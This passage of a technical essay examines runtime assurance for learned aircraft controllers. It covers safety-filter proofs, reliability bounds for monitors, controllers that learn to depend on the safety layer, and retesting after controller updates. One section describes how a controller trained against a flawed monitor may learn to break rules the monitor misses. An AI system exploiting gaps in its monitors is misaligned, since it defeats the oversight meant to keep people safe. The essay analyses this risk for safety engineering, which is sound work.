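Sha's sorting example suggests that the evidence might carry over completely. The wrapper checks every list the fast program produces, so a programmer could replace the fast program daily and never recheck the wrapper. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give the equivalent rule for a vehicle:

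**command = the controller's command, if the predicted state is in the safe set; otherwise the backup's command**

The safe set has to be *control invariant*, which means that some controller can keep the aircraft in it indefinitely. If the aircraft starts in the set and the backup is such a controller, the aircraft never leaves, because at each step either the primary controller's command or the backup's command keeps it in the set. This is true whether the primary controller is a neural network, an expert pilot or a random-number generator.

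The same is true of Guardrails, the blending filter from the X-62A tests, because its backup has full control at the edge of the safe set. Singletary and colleagues say it can filter commands from a person or an AI agent, but they have flown it only with a person's commands.

Flight hours can't support as strong an argument as the proof, because a bound from flight hours applies only to the versions flown. The proof allows for the worst command any controller could send at any moment, including a deliberate attempt to crash. A more capable controller has the same controls as its predecessor, so as long as the proof's premises hold, nobody needs to repeat it when the controller changes.

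### What the proof takes for granted

The proof has four main premises:

1. The model predicts the aircraft's motion accurately.
2. The safety layer has correct information about the aircraft and its surroundings.
3. The fallback works from every state in which the safety layer might need it.
4. The limits capture the hazard.

The theorem behind Guardrails assumes part of the third premise, namely that the backup controller can keep the aircraft forever in the backup set, where the escape manoeuvre ends. If the designer is wrong about that, the theorem's conclusion about the larger safe set fails too.

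Although none of the four premises mentions the primary controller, the controller influences which states the aircraft visits, and a premise can hold in some states and fail in others. For example, a model might be accurate up to 15 degrees of angle of attack and poor at 25. If a controller never exceeds 10 degrees, the error is harmless and may go unnoticed for years. A new controller that has learned to fight at 25 degrees would make the safety layer depend on the model where it is inaccurate.

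A monitor may also depend on assumptions about the controller. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes a monitor that uses precomputed tables to find everywhere an aircraft could be over the next 5 to 20 seconds. When only the current command is available, the calculation assumes either that this command will continue or that no further control will follow. Both assumptions suit a smooth controller better than one that reverses its commands several times a second. The safety guarantee is conditional on the monitor detecting each violation before it happens. The paper also excludes intruder aircraft that nobody can predict or control.

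### A safety layer that is probably perfect

Engineers can rarely be certain that a safety layer has no faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out how much protection engineers can claim from a layer that is only probably fault-free. The question arose from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One is simple and hard-wired, while the other runs about 100,000 lines of code, with a target of no more than one failure per 1,000 demands.

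Multiplying the failure probabilities of two such systems is usually wrong, because both tend to fail on the same difficult demands. Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the simple system by the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. If it is perfect, the plant is protected on every demand. If it is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex system does. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most

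**p_A × p_B**

where p_A is the chance that the complex system fails on that demand and p_B is the chance that the simple one is imperfect. Multiplication is valid here because the simple system either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand, so knowing that it has one doesn't change the odds that the complex system fails this time. In their example, p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, which gives one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for faults common to both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement, and arrive at a total of about one in 50,000.

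An aircraft's primary controller works continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby give it a failure rate instead of a failure probability per demand. A monitor raises an alarm when the controller violates a safety requirement. The bound becomes

**rate of undetected failures ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B**

where F_A is the rate at which the controller violates safety requirements, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M₁ is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor.

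A new controller changes F_A, which corresponds roughly to d in the accident-rate equation. If the monitor stays the same, P_B does too, so engineers would only have to measure F_A again. For example, if P_B is one in 1,000, a controller that violates a requirement once in 1,000 hours adds at most one undetected failure per million hours, and a new controller that violates one once in 100 hours adds at most ten.

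This also avoids a weakness of p, which depends on the mix of demands and so may change with the controller. A perfect monitor handles every mix, so the probability of perfection doesn't depend on the controller, and P_B is the best single quantity to carry over from one controller to the next. Aircraft guidelines already allow a similar division of effort. Littlewood and Rushby cite a suggestion that a system needing Level A assurance, the highest level, could combine a Level C operational channel with a Level A monitor.

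However, the bound covers only failures the monitor doesn't detect. After the alarm, something else still has to keep the aircraft safe. Littlewood and Rushby also say that if final testing reveals even one failure, the claim of perfection fails and developers must replace the whole channel. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel. Quasi-perfection is probably the most that anyone could claim for a filter flying a real jet.

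Even a monitor that works perfectly can fail to protect an aircraft if it checks the wrong property or if other systems ignore its alarm. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fuel computer was generating the right pumping commands but could not send them to the pumps. A separate unit monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier. They recommend taking such properties from the safety case, the documented argument that the aircraft is safe, rather than from the software's requirements. This also helps when the controller changes, because a rule such as "stay 1,000 feet from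 other aircraft" can remain the same even if the flight control software is completely different.

### What a better controller does to each term

A more capable controller may well lower d, because it should approach limits less often if it does the same job more smoothly. But d could also rise, because operators tend to give better software harder jobs and training rewards a controller for using whatever room it has. If the fastest route runs along the edge of a geofence, a controller that has learned to fly fast may routinely fly there.

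The failure probability p rises if the new controller takes the aircraft into states where the model is inaccurate, or approaches limits faster than earlier controllers did, because the fallback then starts from a worse position.

Decisions that no monitor covers increase u. Suppose the safety layer enforces an altitude floor and a minimum separation, and a person used to decide how long the aircraft stayed in the air. If the new controller makes that decision, it can run the aircraft out of fuel while obeying both limits.

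The new controller can even increase s, because a monitor may misclassify unusual flying as a fault. On an American Airlines A300 in May 1997, a monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast, but the monitor registered an equipment fault and triggered a reset, which blanked the main flight displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby don't count this as a failure of the monitor, since it did what its designers had specified. A learned controller that manoeuvres faster than designers expected could cause the same kind of error.

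The following figures are invented. Every row has the same safety layer.

| Controller | d per hour | p | Accidents per million hours from d·p | From u | From s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 0.01 | 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| New one, same job done more smoothly | 0.002 | 0.1% | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| New one, flying nearer the limits | 0.05 | 0.1% | 50 | 5 | 1 | 56 |
| As above, and reaching states where the model is poor | 0.05 | 0.3% | 150 | 5 | 1 | 156 |
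| As above, and making decisions no monitor covers | 0.05 | 0.3% | 150 | 50 | 1 | 201 |

The accident rate in the second row is half the rate in the first, and the rate in the last row is about 13 times the first. A perfect safety layer would reduce the d·p column to zero, but the last controller would still have 51 accidents per million hours, compared with six for the old one.

A higher d also requires stronger evidence about p, even if p itself stays the same. If demands become five times as frequent, p has to be below one in 5,000 instead of one in 1,000 to keep d·p at ten accidents per million hours. Showing this takes about 15,000 demands without a failure, compared with 3,000 before. Tests that were sufficient for the first controller may therefore be insufficient for the second, even though the safety layer has not changed.

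### Training with the safety layer active

Developers can leave the safety layer on during training so that the controller learns without breaking any limits. Hobbs and colleagues recommend training the controller with penalties for unsafe behaviour, the safety layer, or both. But a controller trained with the layer may learn to use it as part of normal flying.

Hamilton and colleagues tested for this with 880 controllers trained to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the craft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The safety layer enforced a speed limit that tightened as the craft got closer. For each combination of settings, the team trained ten controllers, starting the training from a different random point each time. It then ran each controller 100 times and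 compared results with the layer on and off.

The table gives average success rates for one training algorithm and one type of switching layer. "Penalty" means the controller lost reward during training whenever the layer intervened.

| Task | Penalty | Success with the layer on | Success with the layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
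| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers sometimes come to depend on the layer. The clearest case is 2D docking without a penalty for interventions by the layer, where success fell from 92% to 34% when they switched the layer off. A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't prevent it. The penalty may have been too small, at 0.001 for each time step in which the layer intervened, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. A controller that relied on the layer for 100 steps would lose only a tenth of what it gained by docking. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of larger penalties to future work.

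Not every controller in an affected group became dependent, and the team attributes the difference to the random starting point. A developer could therefore retrain the same network on the same task with the same settings and get a dependent controller when the previous one was independent, which makes it hard to treat retraining as a minor update.

With the runtime assurance layer off, the most consistent results came from controllers that had trained without it and lost reward for breaking limits. When training must also be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend penalising the controller whenever the layer intervenes. They also prefer a layer that switches at the last moment to one that makes small corrections earlier, because late switching lets the controller explore more.

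Dependence might not matter if the layer is always on. In 2D docking, the dependent group succeeded 92% of the time with the layer on, more often than the group trained with a penalty. If p were zero, relying on the layer this way would be reasonable. If p is above zero, a dependent controller makes repeated demands on the layer even in routine flight, and the layer could fail on any of them.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a similar effect but treats it as a benefit. Its controllers choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. When the team disabled the safety layer and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a small four-rotor drone. The drone also became less steady, and a measure of its deviations rose from 2.33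 to 6.99. The paper attributes these results to the layer shaping what the controller learns and then giving it a safety floor in operation. Since the test removed the penalty and the layer together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

In another version, the team fixed the waiting time for the pendulum and let the controller learn only the command. The safety layer then intervened on 80.6% of the steps. A controller like that could have an excellent safety record mostly because of the safety layer.

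Training with the layer on also weakens a step in Littlewood and Rushby's argument. To multiply F_A by P_B, they assume that an engineer's beliefs about the controller's failure rate and the monitor's perfection are independent, which they find plausible because the controller and monitor are so different. But if the monitor has a gap and the controller trains against it for millions of hours, the controller may learn to break safety rules in ways the monitor misses. In an invented example, there is a 1% chance that the monitor is faulty. A controller that trained with a sound monitor breaks a safety rule once in 1,000 hours, while one that trained with a faulty monitor does so once in ten hours. The average rate is about two per 1,000 hours, and multiplying it by 1% gives one undetected failure in 50,000 hours. But the frequent violations occur only when the monitor is faulty, so the correct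 bound is 1% of one in ten, or one in 1,000 hours, which is 50 times higher.

Developers could reduce this problem by training with one version of the safety layer and flying with another that a separate team wrote. That wouldn't help if both teams worked from the same mistaken limit.

### What the autopilot hazard analysis left to the pilot

Hobbs and colleagues examined their planned formation-flying test before anyone had built the system. For each signal between the neural network, the safety filter, the aircraft and the crew, they asked what could happen if it was wrong, missing, early or late, or if it lasted too long. Many of the failures they found could happen even if the network worked correctly.

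The filter was intended to be completely independent of the network, but both receive the same position reports. If a report puts the lead aircraft in the wrong place, the network may fly towards the aircraft while the filter detects no danger. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, that failure falls under M₁, and a better network would not prevent it. The plan relies on the safety pilot to compare the instruments with the view outside.

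The filter might also give an unsafe command if the aircraft's angle of attack went beyond the range the filter's designers considered. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to work throughout the range that the aircraft's safety trips allow. This is a good rule for controller changes, because the trips then keep every controller inside the region where engineers have checked the filter. The rule doesn't help with the positions of other aircraft, which the trips don't monitor.

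Sometimes no safe command exists. This could happen if someone switches the filter off and turns it back on when the aircraft is already too close to the leader. The proof doesn't cover that case because it applies only if the aircraft starts in the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues ask for a check before the crew can switch the filter back on, and an alert if the filter can't find a safe command.

Timing and data formats are more mundane risks. The filter's calculation might not finish in its time slot, or one component might send a speed in feet per second to another that uses knots. A new controller could introduce the same kind of mismatch where it connects to the filter. If the controller commanded 300 knots and the filter treated the number as feet per second, the aircraft would slow to 178 knots. If the network sends nothing, the plan is for the filter to use the network's last command.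 That is sensible for a controller that changes its commands slowly, but half a second into a hard turn the last command may already be wrong.

Finally, while avoiding a collision, the filter itself might steer the aircraft into the leader's jet wash, which it isn't designed to account for. The plan relies on the safety pilot to manage that risk and many of the others, and a more capable controller wouldn't remove the need for a safety pilot.

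### What to retest after an update

An update shouldn't require repeating every test, or runtime assurance would lose much of its practical value. How much to retest depends on what has changed.

| Change | Evidence that carries over | What needs retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for the same job | Proof of the safety layer; tests of the switch and fallback | How often demands arise and of what kind; dependence on the layer; timing |
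| Faster manoeuvres or a wider flight envelope | Proof and tests for the old envelope | The model and fallback in the new states; false trips |
| New sensors or computers | Proof, provided the inputs are still correct | Faults shared by controller and monitor; delays and missing data |
| New decisions | Protection against hazards already covered | The hazard analysis, and any monitor it shows to be missing |

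Engineers can start with simulation, where switching the safety layer off is harmless. Hamilton and colleagues' comparison takes only two sets of runs for each new controller, one with the layer on and one with it off. A large gap between them would reveal, before the controller flew, that it depends on the layer. The same runs would show how often the controller approaches each limit, how fast, and in what states. If these conditions are within the range the team has already tested the layer in, the old evidence about p is still relevant. Otherwise, the team needs provoked tests in the new states.

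Real flights then have to confirm the demand rate, which is much easier than confirming an accident rate. In the invented example, the old controller would cause about three demands in 300 hours and the one flying nearer the limits about 15, a difference a team would probably notice. Comparing their accident rates directly would take at least tens of thousands of hours. Being able to compare fairly common trips instead of very rare accidents is perhaps the most useful thing runtime assurance offers people who update controllers often, but it works only if someone counts the trips and looks for missed demands.

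When a controller is allowed to make new kinds of decisions, someone has to work through what could go wrong with each, because more flight hours won't reveal a missing monitor unless the hazard happens to occur. Baheri and colleagues propose continuing this work after deployment by collecting cases in which a learned component meets situations unlike those in its training, and using them to improve the design. That is sensible for rare situations, but on an aircraft in service the first such case could be an accident.

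### What swapping controllers on the X-62A tests

The X-62A looks like a natural test of whether evidence carries over, because at least six organisations have flown learned controllers on it under the same kind of safety trips. Kohler reports that in April 2026 the Test Pilot School added a third-party controller from outside the prime contractor, and that ground testing for both of that month's campaigns took less than three months. This is good evidence that engineers can connect different controllers to one aircraft without redesigning its protection. It also supports the idea that trips based on the aircraft's own state don't need information about the controller.

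Swapping controllers tests the safety layer only if the controllers do things that require it to intervene, and nobody has published how often each controller tripped it. It is also unclear whether later controllers were more capable in a way that matters to the safety layer. A controller that intercepts a target using an infrared sensor has a new skill, but it may put less strain on the aircraft than an earlier one built for dogfighting. The safety pilot and the restricted flight envelope also stayed in place throughout, so the swaps are weaker evidence about an aircraft that has neither.

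The school could turn these swaps into an experiment by flying several controllers through the same test points and publishing each one's demands, trips and closest approaches to each limit. Differences in how often demands arose would show how far d depends on the controller. If the aircraft overshot its limits more after one controller's trips than after another's, p would depend on the controller too. Few other aircraft would suit this comparison, which needs a fixed airframe and a fixed safety layer that accepts software from many developers. Kohler reports that the next upgrade will add a radar, more computing power and modern data links. After that, a difference between an old controller and a new one could also be due to changes in the aircraft.
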